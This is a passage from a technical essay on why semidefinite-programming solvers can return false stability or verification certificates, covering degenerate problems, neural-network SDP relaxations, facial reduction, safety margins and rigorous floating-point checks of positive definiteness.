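Now let x₁₁ be a small positive number ε. Then x₁₃ can be (1 − ε)/2 if x₃₃ is large enough, and x₂₂ only has to be ε. The matrix is positive semidefinite, violates one equation by ε, and has an objective value of 2ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, the objective is almost zero, although the true optimum is 1. Zhu and colleagues call this a "fake" solution, and they can make its violation and duality gap as small as they like. The only visible sign of the problem is the size of x₃₃, which again has to be about 25 million.

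They then ran MOSEK on the problem as written, and it returned errors of 0.5 and 0.71, which are too large to mislead anyone. After a change of coordinates that left the true gap at 1, the largest of the six DIMACS errors was 8 × 10⁻⁵ and the primal residual was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so a user could easily mistake the result for a solution.

### Polynomial problems are often degenerate

Monniaux studied a method for proving that polynomial inequalities cannot all hold at once. The idea is to multiply the inequalities by sums of squares and add them up to get −1, which is a contradiction. For y² − 2 ≥ 0 and 1 − y⁴ ≥ 0, one such proof is

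(2/3 + y²/3)(y² − 2) + (1/3)(1 − y⁴) = −1.

As with other SOS certificates, the search is an SDP.

Monniaux argues that the solution set of this SDP generally has an empty interior. If the interior were nonempty, some solution would have a ball of other solutions around it, so a small enough error in computing it would still give a solution. With an empty interior, the solutions all lie in a hyperplane, which a floating-point answer almost always misses. More digits bring the answer closer to the hyperplane but generally not onto it. For example, binary floating point cannot represent a solution with x = 2/3 exactly at any precision.

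In one example, Monniaux substitutes y = 3a + b + 1 into the inequalities above. The resulting search has three free parameters, and every solution satisfies −9α₁ + α₂ = −10. One solution is (2, 8, 79), but the solvers SDPA and DSDP both stopped without finding a solution. Numerical solving worked once he used the equation to eliminate α₂. But he found the equation by algebra, and in general finding such an equation may be as hard as finding an exact solution, in which case the numerical solver saves no work. He supports the word "generally" with worked examples, not a theorem about how often degeneracy occurs.

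Extra precision does help with problems that are only ill-conditioned. *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies* (Kočvara, 2026) tests solvers on a sequence of increasingly large SOS relaxations whose exact optimal values have a known formula. At order 11 the exact value is −0.0101, but MOSEK returned −0.0153 and CSDP about −0.015. Some double-precision solvers reported a wrong value as optimal. The wrong values formed a smooth curve as the order increased, so a plot would not have revealed the errors. A solver with about four times the usual precision matched the formula.

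### Deep networks and vanishing interiors

The most direct evidence about neural networks comes from robustness verification, which checks whether any small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) studies a standard SDP relaxation of this problem for feed-forward ReLU networks. The relaxation stacks the number 1, the input and the outputs of all layers into one vector v. It then replaces vvᵀ with a matrix M, which is required only to be positive semidefinite and satisfy certain linear constraints. For a neuron with input a and output x, the ReLU becomes x ≥ 0, x ≥ a and x(x − a) = 0, with entries of M in place of the products. Upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output add further constraints.

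To test for strict feasibility, they maximised a number t such that M − tI is positive semidefinite and M satisfies all the constraints. The optimal t is the largest margin of any solution, and the problem is strictly feasible exactly when this margin is positive. They ran the test in 512-bit arithmetic, about 154 decimal digits, on networks with 20 neurons per layer and images shrunk to 5×5 pixels. Ten images and five trained networks gave 50 instances per dataset at each depth. The averages cover only the instances that the solver finished.

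| Layers | MNIST solved | Average largest margin | Fashion-MNIST solved | Average largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 98% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 98% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 98% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 98% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 94% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 18% | −4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 26% | −2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 12 | 2% | −8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4% | −6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16 | 0% | – | 0% | – |

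Ueda and colleagues conclude that strict feasibility is lost at around ten layers, which is slightly stronger than their results justify. Running the network on any permitted input gives a feasible M, so the true optimum can't be negative, and the negative averages must be numerical error of up to about 10⁻⁹. Between four and eight layers, the margin fell by a factor of 20 to 30 for every two layers added. At that rate it would be around 10⁻¹⁰ at ten layers, which this test could not distinguish from zero. The difference between 10⁻¹⁰ and zero hardly matters for a double-precision solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

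They also prove that strict feasibility fails if any neuron's output is zero for every permitted input, because that neuron's diagonal entry in M must then be zero. Preprocessing removes the inactive neurons it can find, but finding all of them is about as hard as the original verification problem. Their second result is that the margin is at most the squared length of any neuron's weight-and-bias vector, times a factor of at least 1. This bound can explain margins of 10⁻¹⁰ only if some neuron has weights of around 10⁻⁵ or less, so the margin's collapse with depth remains mostly an empirical finding.

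They removed the constraints in turn to find which were responsible. Without the ReLU equation x(x − a) = 0, the measured margin was still positive at 16 layers, but only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Without the bounds on the layers after the input, the margin was 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ at eight layers and 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ at ten.

This suggested two of their five remedies, which were to loosen the ReLU equation to a tolerance of 0.01 and to drop the later layers' bounds. The other three were to replace the ReLU constraints with looser ones based on the leaky ReLU, to rescale the matrix, and to rescale the weights. They tested all five on 350 instances with full-size MNIST images, using ordinary double-precision SDPA, and counted a problem as solved if the duality gap was below 10⁻⁶. For networks with up to six layers, every method solved at least 98% of the problems.

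| Layers | Bounds dropped | ReLU equation loosened | Either rescaling | Leaky ReLU | Earlier method SDP-IP | Earlier method LayerSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 82% | 98% | 82% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| 12 | 100% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ueda and colleagues report solving 88% of the problems that the earlier methods could not solve, which made up 41% of the total. The table's percentages match these figures if both earlier methods failed on about 144 of the 350 instances and dropping the bounds solved about 127 of those. Dropping the bounds reduced accuracy only slightly, while loosening the ReLU equation weakened the results noticeably. However, dropping the bounds can solve more problems without restoring strict feasibility. It solved every instance at 12 layers, but the 512-bit test still found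 no positive margin at that depth with the same bounds dropped.

They also ran the test in double precision on four networks from earlier verification research, with one instance each. The computed optima ranged from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for a two-layer network to −1.8 × 10⁻⁴ for a nine-layer one. A negative optimum is impossible, so the errors are as large as the margins and the results are weak confirmation.

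### What carries over to stability certificates

None of these problems is a stability certificate. The closest case is a recurrent network unrolled over k steps, which is a k-layer feed-forward network with the same weights in every layer. Both theoretical results apply to the same relaxation of this network, because neither proof requires the layers to differ. Contraction adds another difficulty, because a neuron's diagonal entry in M is at most the square of its upper bound. If the bounds start at 1 and halve at every step, the margin after 15 steps is below 10⁻⁹. Rescaling the states would remove this effect, though Ueda and colleagues tried a similar rescaling and it did little for their networks.

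The unknowns in the LMI, P and Λ, make up a proof, whereas M describes possible runs of the network. F stays a 2n×2n matrix however long the network runs, so the collapse with the number of steps does not occur here. An inactive neuron causes no problem either, because if its row of W is zero, its λᵢ appears only on the diagonal of F and we can make λᵢ as large as we like. Poor conditioning is still possible with a deep feed-forward controller, because each layer adds rows to the matrix and the multipliers may need very different sizes.

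For the recurrent network, strict feasibility fails only at the best rate that the LMI can certify. Suppose P and Λ are valid at a rate ρ₀, with P positive definite. Raise the rate to ρ and add a small number δ to every λᵢ. This adds to F the matrix

[[(ρ² − ρ₀²)P, −δWᵀ], [−δW, 2δI]],

which is positive definite if δ is small enough. The new F is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a positive definite one, so it is positive definite. Every rate above the best one therefore has certificates with a positive margin, while minimising ρ pushes the solver towards the one rate that may have none. The neuron with w = 1 is degenerate at ρ = 1 because 1 is its best rate.

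Controller design has similar exact conditions. Waki and Sebe prove that a standard H∞ LMI is strictly feasible if and only if the plant is stabilisable, meaning that the controller can influence every mode that does not die out on its own. The dual fails to be strictly feasible under much more ordinary conditions, for instance when some input can keep a non-growing motion of the plant from appearing in the measured error. Such a plant can make the solver inaccurate, but the LMI still has positive definite solutions, and the returned matrices may well be valid.

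### Facial reduction

If every solution lies on the boundary of the cone, one can restate the problem on a face, a part of the boundary that contains all the solutions and is itself a smaller cone of positive semidefinite matrices. Facial reduction looks for a nonzero positive semidefinite matrix S with tr(SF) = 0 for every choice of the unknowns. Any feasible F must then map the range of S to zero, which removes at least one dimension. The procedure repeats until no such S exists. If the original problem was feasible, the remaining problem is strictly feasible.

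For the neuron with w = 1, S = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] works. F must then equal r[[1, −1], [−1, 1]] for some number r ≥ 0, and comparing entries gives P = Λ = r. The 2×2 matrix inequality reduces to r ≥ 0, which r = 1 satisfies strictly.

Larger problems may need several rounds. *On the Singularity Degree of Shor Relaxations for 0-1 Programs* (2026) notes that linear programs never need more than one, and gives an SDP in which the diagonal entries vanish one after another over n rounds. Finding S requires solving another SDP about as hard as the original, and Waki and Sebe point out that each round needs an exact solution. They therefore consider the general algorithm impractical, and for H∞ problems they build S from known properties of the plant. *Semidefinite Relaxations for Collision-Free Motion Planning* (2026) likewise has a formula for S, and eliminating the equality constraints is the only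 reduction needed there.

Permenter and Parrilo (2017), in *Partial facial reduction*, search only for matrices S that are diagonal or diagonally dominant. In a diagonally dominant matrix, each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Either search is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly if necessary. Any S found this way is valid, but the search may miss others.

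One of their examples is a Lyapunov stability problem for a rimless wheel, a simple model of a walking robot. The original SDP took 111 seconds to solve, and its largest DIMACS error was 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the returned matrices were 0.09 away from the space containing every exact solution. After the reduction, that distance was 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and solving took 1.8 seconds, plus 0.8 seconds for the linear programs. The DIMACS errors barely changed, so they did not reveal the problem.

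Sieve-SDP, the method of Zhu and colleagues, is simpler still. It looks for a single equation tr(AX) = 0 in which A is positive definite on some rows and columns and zero elsewhere, then deletes those rows and columns from the problem. If the right-hand side is negative instead of zero, the problem is infeasible. Equations like this occur in SOS problems. For example, writing x² + 1 with the monomials 1, x and x² gives Q₃₃ = 0 because there is no x⁴ term. The core of Sieve-SDP is about 60 lines of Matlab. It reduced 18 of the 98 problems in one collection, as many as Permenter and Parrilo's methods did.

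These shortcuts are less suited to stability LMIs. For the single neuron, S = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] is diagonally dominant, so the linear program can find it, but the search over diagonal matrices misses it. Sieve-SDP also misses it because S is singular. For the two-neuron rotation, the only S, up to scale, is [[I, Wᵀ], [W, I]]. Each row has a diagonal entry of 1 and off-diagonal entries with absolute values 0.6 and 0.8, so S is not diagonally dominant, and all these methods miss it.

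Even the full algorithm has to start from exact data. When the weights are rounded to double precision, the two-neuron problem has no solution. A facial reduction that ignored errors of 10⁻¹⁶ would produce a certificate that is valid for the exact rotation but not for the network with rounded weights. Exact rational arithmetic can certify some degenerate problems, but only if it uses the network's actual weights.

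## Building a safety margin into the inequality

If a problem has solutions well inside the cone, the simplest protection against solver error is to replace the theorem's constraint F ⪰ 0 with the stronger F ⪰ εI for some small positive ε. An answer that misses the stronger inequality by less than ε still satisfies the original one. In the inequality form of an SDP, this only changes the constant matrix from F₀ to F₀ − εI, so any solver can handle it. The margin doesn't help when all of a problem's solutions are singular, as with the neuron with w = 1 at ρ = 1.

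Many stability theorems already contain a strict inequality, F ≻ 0, but typing a strict sign into a modelling tool has no useful effect. *Strict inequalities*, a documentation page for the Matlab modelling tool YALMIP, explains that minimising x subject to x > 0 has no solution, because there is always a smaller positive number. Older versions of YALMIP accepted strict inequalities but treated them as non-strict without warning, and the current version no longer allows them. The page recommends checking the solution afterwards and, if the check fails, adding an explicit numerical margin to the constraint. A margin of 10⁻¹⁵ is useless because it is far smaller than solver tolerances, which are around 10⁻⁸.

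### How large ε has to be

With the stronger constraint, the solver's internal matrix S should equal F − εI, so the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least ε minus the largest absolute eigenvalue of the residual R = F − εI − S. If F has N rows and no entry of R exceeds δ in absolute value, no eigenvalue of R exceeds Nδ, so setting ε = Nδ is enough. For a network of 100 neurons, F has 200 rows, and this margin is 2 × 10⁻⁶ when δ = 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 when δ is SCS's default tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

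Roux uses this rule for SOS certificates, where the residual is an error in the polynomial's coefficients. He spreads each coefficient error evenly over the entries of Q that contribute to it. This gives a matrix E, with entries no larger than δ in absolute value, such that Q + E reproduces the polynomial exactly. If Q has s rows and Q − sδI ⪰ 0, then Q + E ⪰ 0, and the polynomial is a sum of squares. Nobody has to compute E, because the argument covers every matrix with entries that small. The padding sδ is 10⁻⁵ when s = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁸.

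Roux's example polynomial 2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴ has some certificates with room for padding and others without. Setting Q₁₂ = −3 and Q₃₃ = 5 gives a singular matrix, which a tiny error could invalidate. With Q₁₂ = −2 and Q₃₃ = 3, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.65, so the certificate could tolerate coefficient errors of up to 0.2. Requesting padding steers the solver towards matrices like the second.

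The factor N or s covers the worst case, in which all the errors reinforce one another. Errors with random signs would typically produce eigenvalues of up to about 2√N·δ, or 63δ instead of 1,000δ for a matrix with 1,000 rows. The rule therefore usually gives a larger margin than necessary, but only if δ is correct.

The user must choose the padding before the run, when δ is still unknown. Roux derives the padding from the solver's stopping criterion, which limits the final residual. Because solvers report relative residuals, the user must first multiply the tolerance by the number the solver divides by. A run can also end at a looser tolerance than planned. If MOSEK stalls and accepts an answer at 10⁻⁵, a matrix with 1,000 rows needs padding of 0.01, a thousand times what the user requested. The user must therefore recompute δ from the returned matrix after the run.

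### Fixing the scale first

A value of ε means little unless the scale of P and Λ is fixed. F scales with P and Λ, so scaling them down shrinks the violation of an invalid certificate without making it valid.

For a neuron with w = 2, ρ = 1 and P = Λ = 10⁻⁹, the eigenvalues of F are −10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁹. The negative eigenvalue violates the inequality by a tenth of a typical tolerance, so a solver can report the problem as feasible. But the network x⁺ = tanh(2x) has rest points near ±0.96, and every nonzero starting state converges to one of them instead of to zero.

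The normalisation P ⪰ I removes this false pass. For P = 1, the largest margin that any Λ can achieve is

(ρ² − w²) / (1 + w²),

which is −0.6 at w = 2 and ρ = 1. A larger P only makes it more negative. The violation is now at least 60 million times the tolerance, instead of a tenth of it.

Padding would also have rejected the tiny certificate, but much less decisively. With ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and no normalisation, P = Λ = 0 misses the padded inequality by 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is only twice the tolerance. A solver that fell back to a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would accept it. Normalisation alone isn't enough either. For the neuron with w = 1 + 10⁻⁹, the formula gives a best margin of −10⁻⁹ even with P = 1. That violation is within the tolerance, so padding is needed to rule out a false certificate.

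In *Check the (in)feasibility of a LMI problem* (2017), a thread on YALMIP's forum, a user tested a published LMI for systems with time delays. With the parameter h set to 1,000, the output included values of about −2 × 10⁻⁹ and −7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the user asked whether this was a numerical problem. Johan Löfberg, YALMIP's developer, replied that setting all the unknown matrices to zero satisfied the constraints.

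YALMIP's *Semidefinite programming* offers two ways to exclude zero in a Lyapunov problem: requiring P ⪰ I, or fixing the trace of P at 1. The first also keeps P away from singularity. With a fixed trace, the meaning of ε depends on the number of neurons, since a 100×100 matrix with trace 1 has an average eigenvalue of 0.01. The page uses the trace condition for a linear system with three states and sets no objective. The solver returned a P with a smallest eigenvalue of 0.20 and a margin of 1.14 in the decrease condition, so errors of 10⁻⁸ are irrelevant to such a certificate.

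The constraint P ⪰ I limits the scale of P only from below. In exact arithmetic, a strictly feasible stability LMI can therefore meet any margin ε, because scaling up P and Λ scales up the margin too. Rounding errors also grow with the matrices, so a margin obtained with very large matrices gives less protection than its size suggests. Bounding P from above or fixing its trace makes margins comparable between runs.

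### Optimising uses up the margin

Users usually want the fastest decay rate or the smallest gain, and Roux notes that optimizing an objective tends to push the solution to the border of the cone. For the neuron with w = 0.9 and P = Λ = 1, F is singular at the best rate, ρ = 0.9, so the margin is zero. At ρ = 0.91, the determinant of F is 0.0181 and the margin is about 0.01.

The rate multiplies P in the LMI, so a solver can't treat both as unknowns in one SDP. The usual method is bisection, which fixes ρ, tests feasibility, and halves the interval. Bisection ends as close to the best rate as the tolerance allows and can overshoot it. At ρ = 0.9 − 10⁻⁹, the neuron's best margin is about −10⁻⁹, which passes a feasibility test with tolerance 10⁻⁸ even though no certificate exists at that rate.

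The same thing happens in other fields that turn SDP solutions into proofs. *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming* (2016) computes upper bounds on long-run averages in the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos. If the polynomial basis has no superfluous terms, the SDP for a fixed bound U is strictly feasible when U is above the optimum, has only singular solutions when U equals the optimum, and is infeasible when U is below it.

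A slightly weaker claim is usually much easier to prove. For the single neuron with P = 1, the largest margin at ρ = 0.9001 is 10⁻⁴, which is 5,000 times the padding required for a 2×2 matrix at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. The practical loss is negligible, since both ρ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.9001 guarantee that the state shrinks by a factor of 1,000 within 66 steps. At ρ = 0.91, the guarantee for the same reduction is 74 steps.

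Larger networks also have a margin at any rate ρ above the best rate ρ₀, provided some P ≻ 0 and Λ are valid at ρ₀. Increasing every multiplier entry by a small enough fixed multiple of ρ² − ρ₀² gives a margin at least proportional to ρ² − ρ₀², although the constant of proportionality may be tiny for a badly conditioned network.

One can therefore solve the problem twice, first to find the optimal value and then, with the value fixed slightly worse than optimal, to find a certificate well inside the cone. *Upper bounds for packings of spheres of several radii* (2012) does this for bounds on how densely spheres can fill space. After finding the optimum z*, it drops the objective and adds a constraint that keeps the value within η = 10⁻⁵ of z*. Without an objective, most solvers return the analytic centre, the point where the determinants of the constrained matrices have the largest product.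 The paper notes that η must be small enough not to spoil the bound but large enough to leave a good interior solution.

The second step can also maximise the margin directly:

maximise t subject to F ⪰ tI, P ⪰ I and an upper limit on P.

This problem also has an objective, and its optimum is also on a border, but the matrix that becomes singular there is F − tI. F keeps a margin of t, less the solver's error. Because t can be negative, this version also measures how far an infeasible problem is from feasibility. The manual for PENBMI, a solver distributed with TOMLAB, poses feasibility problems this way, with the sign reversed and bounds on the unknowns. It calls a problem strictly feasible if the margin exceeds 10⁻⁶, and feasible but not strictly so if the margin is within 10⁻⁶ of zero. With P fixed at 1, the second category would include the neuron with w = 1 + 10⁻⁹, even though it has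 no certificate.

The two versions of the second step give different points. In the earlier problem of minimising P for w = 0.9 and Λ = ρ = 1, the optimum is P ≈ 0.564. If P is allowed to exceed this by up to 10⁻⁵, the analytic centre is about halfway along the allowed range and has a margin of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. The largest margin, 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, is at the upper end of the range. Both margins are at least a hundred times the padding of 2 × 10⁻⁸.

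*Computation of minimal periods for ordinary differential equations* (Parker and Goluskin, 2025) shows that a safety margin can reduce accuracy only slightly. The paper proves lower bounds on the period of any repeating motion of a system. Near the optimal bound, the numerical matrices tended to have slightly negative eigenvalues, so Parker and Goluskin validated slightly suboptimal bounds instead. In both chaotic systems they studied, the validated bounds matched the periods of known orbits to at least five digits.

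A margin is also useful when a later step changes the solution. *A Hierarchy of Exact Lower Bounds on the Laughlin Spectral Gap* (2026), a quantum physics paper, starts from a nearly optimal solution whose matrices all have eigenvalues of at least γ, which it calls a "PSD buffer". This solution may violate the linear equations, and the buffer leaves room for the correction that makes them hold. Stability certificates need a smaller repair of the same kind. Resetting a multiplier entry from −10⁻¹⁰ to zero changes F slightly, and the margin has to cover that change as well.

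### When the margin is too large

A margin shrinks the set of acceptable certificates and can leave it empty. For the single neuron with P = 1 and ρ = 1, requiring ε = 10⁻⁵ excludes every weight between about 0.99999 and 1, although the neuron is stable for all of them. A result of "infeasible" then means only that no certificate has that margin at that scale. Once the user recognises that the margin caused the failure, they can lower ε, tighten the solver's tolerance or accept a worse rate.

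The risk increases when a method solves many small problems in sequence. *Breaking Dense Structures* (Möhlmann and Theel, 2015) studies hybrid systems, which switch between several modes of continuous motion, as a cruise control does. The method looks for one Lyapunov function per mode, with conditions linking the functions wherever the system can switch. To keep the SDPs small, it treats one cycle of modes at a time. It replaces the full set of valid functions for that cycle with a few computed examples and their nonnegative combinations, then moves on to the next cycle.

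Möhlmann and Theel add "gaps" to the constraints to guard against numerical errors, and report that these sometimes make the feasible set empty. Each step of their method shrinks the set both by adding gaps and by keeping only a few examples from it. A system with many interlocking cycles needs many steps, so the method can fail even if a Lyapunov function exists. To reduce the number of steps, they restructure the graph of modes.

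### A check and a fallback at every layer

Some methods for neural networks also work in sequence. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a feed-forward network for inputs within a given ball. The method solves a small SDP for each layer i to choose its multiplier Λᵢ, instead of solving one large LMI for the whole network. It then uses Λᵢ to compute a matrix Mᵢ, which carries information from the earlier layers to the next and must be positive definite. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that every small SDP is feasible under a mild condition on the activation slopes, but a solver can still return a multiplier that violates the constraint.

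The algorithm therefore tests the matrix inequality again after each solve. The most accurate variant gives every neuron its own multiplier. If its solution fails the test, the algorithm considers a simpler SDP with one multiplier λᵢ shared across the layer, and a closed-form solution that needs no solver. It uses whichever valid option has the better objective value. If the simpler SDP also fails, it uses the closed-form solution.

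For activation slopes between 0 and 1, the formula is λᵢ = 2/σᵢ, where σᵢ is the largest eigenvalue of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ. The new matrix is

Mᵢ = λᵢI − (λᵢ²/4)WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ.

The subtracted term has eigenvalues between 0 and λᵢ/2, so the eigenvalues of Mᵢ lie between λᵢ/2 and λᵢ. The fallback therefore has a built-in margin of at least half the largest eigenvalue of Mᵢ. Xu and Sivaranjani say that it "does not suffer numerical issues". That is too strong for a floating-point computation, but a matrix whose eigenvalues differ by at most a factor of two is very easy to invert accurately.

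A fixed ε would work badly here. If every weight matrix has norm 2.5, the top of the range in the random test networks, λᵢ is at most 0.32 times λᵢ₋₁. After 20 layers the margin is below 10⁻¹⁰, but the matrix has shrunk with it and is no closer to singular relative to its size. A threshold of 10⁻⁸ would reject the matrix needlessly.

Two further safeguards keep the multipliers at similar scales. If a ReLU neuron is always on or always off within the input ball, its multiplier can grow indefinitely without changing the optimum, so a solver may return a very large value. Xu and Sivaranjani exclude such neurons from the SDP in the most accurate variant, then set their multipliers to a moderate multiple of the average for the others (100 in their experiments). They also cap all the multipliers.

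The final Lipschitz bound comes from the multipliers, not the solver's objective values. An inaccurate multiplier can therefore loosen the bound, but the bound is still valid if the matrices passed between the layers are positive definite. The published pseudocode checks whether a computed matrix is positive definite without allowing for rounding errors. This check should catch a clear solver failure, but a borderline matrix could still pass.

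Requiring F ⪰ εI makes a rigorous check likely to succeed, but the check still has to be run on the matrices the solver returns. Those matrices may violate the constraint by more than ε, and even a computed smallest eigenvalue of 0.01 does not prove that F is positive definite without a bound on the floating-point error.

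## Proving positive definiteness with floating-point arithmetic

When a library routine computes a smallest eigenvalue of 0.01 for F, that value is an eigenvalue of a slightly different matrix, because the routine rounds at every step. In good routines, the resulting error is a small multiple of 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest eigenvalue. If F has a few hundred rows and entries around 1, its true smallest eigenvalue is almost certainly positive. But a proof needs an explicit, proven bound on the error. A computed smallest eigenvalue above that bound would prove F ≻ 0.

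Such bounds are hard to derive for eigenvalue routines, which iterate until a stopping test passes. The Cholesky factorisation is easier to analyse because it is a short, fixed sequence of operations. Whether it runs to completion also indicates whether the matrix is positive definite.

### The Cholesky algorithm

The algorithm looks for an upper triangular matrix R with M = RᵀR. If R exists, then xᵀMx = |Rx|², which is never negative. Comparing the entries of M and RᵀR one at a time gives a formula for each entry of R. For an s×s matrix, the algorithm goes through the columns j = 1, …, s and does two things in each:

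1. For i = 1, …, j − 1, compute Rᵢⱼ = (Mᵢⱼ − R₁ᵢR₁ⱼ − … − Rᵢ₋₁,ᵢRᵢ₋₁,ⱼ) / Rᵢᵢ.
2. Compute Rⱼⱼ = √(Mⱼⱼ − R₁ⱼ² − … − Rⱼ₋₁,ⱼ²).

The number under the square root, called the pivot, is the smallest value of xᵀMx over vectors with xⱼ = 1 and zeros in all later positions. In exact arithmetic, every pivot is therefore positive if M is positive definite, so a negative pivot shows that M is not. For the neuron with w = 0.9 and P = Λ = ρ = 1, the algorithm gives R₁₁ = 1, R₁₂ = −0.9 and R₂₂ = √0.19 ≈ 0.436.

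Martin-Dorel and Roux (2023), in *ValidSDP*, warn that with rounding the algorithm can succeed on a matrix that is not positive semidefinite. This happens for the neuron with w = 1 when Λ = 1 and P = 1 + 2⁻²⁷, or about 1 + 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. The determinant of F is −2⁻⁵⁴, so F has a negative eigenvalue. In double precision, R₁₁ rounds to 1 + 2⁻²⁸, R₁₂ to −(1 − 2⁻²⁸) and R₁₂² to 1 − 2⁻²⁷, which is exactly F₂₂. The last computed pivot is therefore zero, and the algorithm finishes without having to take the square root of a negative number.

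Requiring strictly positive pivots would catch this case but not others. One example is the 22×22 identity matrix with its last row and column replaced by twenty entries of 2⁻²⁸, one of 1 − 2⁻⁵³, and a 1 on the diagonal. The true last pivot is about −2⁻⁵⁴. A program that subtracts the squares one at a time loses the first twenty, since each is too small to change 1, and computes a pivot of +2⁻⁵². These lost terms add up, so a safe error bound has to grow with the size of the matrix.

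### Rump's theorem

Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, gives a test that uses only ordinary floating-point operations and accounts for every rounding error, including underflow, where a result is too close to zero for the format. In the form that Roux uses, the first step is to compute

c = (s + 1)ε / (1 − (s + 1)ε) · tr(M) + 4s(2(s + 1) + maxᵢ Mᵢᵢ)η.

In double precision, ε = 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ bounds the relative error of one operation, and η = 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵ bounds the absolute error from underflow. If floating-point Cholesky factorization succeeds on M − cI, then M is positive definite.

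Because of rounding, the computed matrix R satisfies RᵀR = M − cI + Δ, where Δ is an error matrix. Each entry of R takes at most about s + 1 roundings, so |Δᵢⱼ| is at most about (s + 1)ε times the product of the lengths of columns i and j of R. The squares of those lengths are close to Mᵢᵢ and Mⱼⱼ. The matrix with entries √(MᵢᵢMⱼⱼ) has tr(M) as its only nonzero eigenvalue, which is why the trace appears in c. No eigenvalue of Δ exceeds c in absolute value, and RᵀR has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of M − cI is at least −c. Adding cI back raises each eigenvalue by c, so M has no negative eigenvalues.

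For the single neuron, s = 2 and the trace is 2, so c is 6ε, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and diagonal entries of 1, c is about 10⁻¹⁰. The underflow term is around 10⁻³²² for the neuron and is negligible at ordinary scales. In the false success above, subtracting c changes the pivot from zero to slightly below −10⁻¹⁵, so the test correctly fails.

Roux requires the stored diagonal entries to be no larger than Mᵢᵢ − c, so a program has to round this subtraction down. Overflow can produce NaN ("not a number"), and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. The program should therefore continue only when a pivot is greater than zero, because a check that stops it only when a pivot is less than zero would let NaN through. The value of ε depends on every operation rounding as the IEEE 754 standard prescribes. A graphics processor that multiplies matrices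 in reduced precision would need a larger ε.

### Checking a neural LMI

Rump's theorem applies to a matrix whose entries are stored exactly. The entries of F are products and sums of stored numbers, so computing them introduces more rounding errors. Interval arithmetic bounds these errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound, and rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up after every operation.

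Rounding to nearest would not be safe. In Roux's example, adding the intervals [0, 1] and [0, 2⁻⁸⁰] with rounding to nearest gives [0, 1], which misses the possible sum 1 + 2⁻⁸⁰. Where a language offers no reliable way to change the rounding direction, a program can round to nearest and then move each endpoint outwards to the next floating-point number, which makes the intervals slightly wider but keeps them correct.

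For the network x⁺ = φ(Wx), the full check goes as follows.

1. Take the stored values of W, P, Λ and ρ as exact numbers. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so the claim now concerns definite real numbers. Weights stored in single precision convert to double precision without error. If P is not perfectly symmetric, copy its upper triangle into the lower one.
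2. Compute each entry of F = [[ρ²P, −WᵀΛ], [−ΛW, 2Λ − P]] in interval arithmetic. Let F̂ be a symmetric matrix of floating-point numbers near the midpoints, and let r be an upper bound on the distance from any entry of F̂ to the far end of its interval.
3. Subtract Nr from the diagonal of F̂, where N is the number of rows. No entry of the true F differs from F̂ by more than r, so by the padding rule F̂ − NrI ≻ 0 implies F ≻ 0.
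4. Compute c for this matrix, rounding up, subtract it as well, and run Cholesky.
5. Check in the same way that P ≻ 0, and check that every λᵢ ≥ 0 and that ρ < 1.

For 100 neurons and entries of around 1, F has 200 rows, r is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and Nr is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The constant c is larger, at 4.5 × 10⁻¹². Allowing the same amount again for rounding inside the factorisation, any matrix with a margin above about 10⁻¹¹ should pass. If the user requested a margin of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the value the padding rule gives for this size, and solver errors removed 99.99% of it, the remaining 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ would still be about twenty times the margin required to pass.

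Step 5 adds little for this network, because F ≻ 0 already forces P and Λ to be positive. The blocks ρ²P and 2Λ − P lie on the diagonal of F, and every diagonal block of a positive definite matrix is positive definite. Not every stability LMI forces P to be positive. For the unstable plant x⁺ = 2x, the decrease condition is P − 2·P·2 > 0. P = −1 satisfies it, since the left-hand side is then 3, and only the separate check on P rejects this certificate.

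The neuron with w = 0.9 passes easily. Since P = Λ = ρ = 1, computing F involves no rounding, and r = 0. After subtracting c, the second pivot is still about 0.19. This proof applies to the stored weight, which is larger than 0.9 by 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁷. An interval about 10⁻¹⁶ wide is enough to cover the decimal number 0.9 too, and that width is negligible next to a margin of 0.1. Because the check proves a strict inequality, convergence to zero follows even at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.95, the interval for ρ² has positive width, but the margin is about 0.05 and the check still passes.

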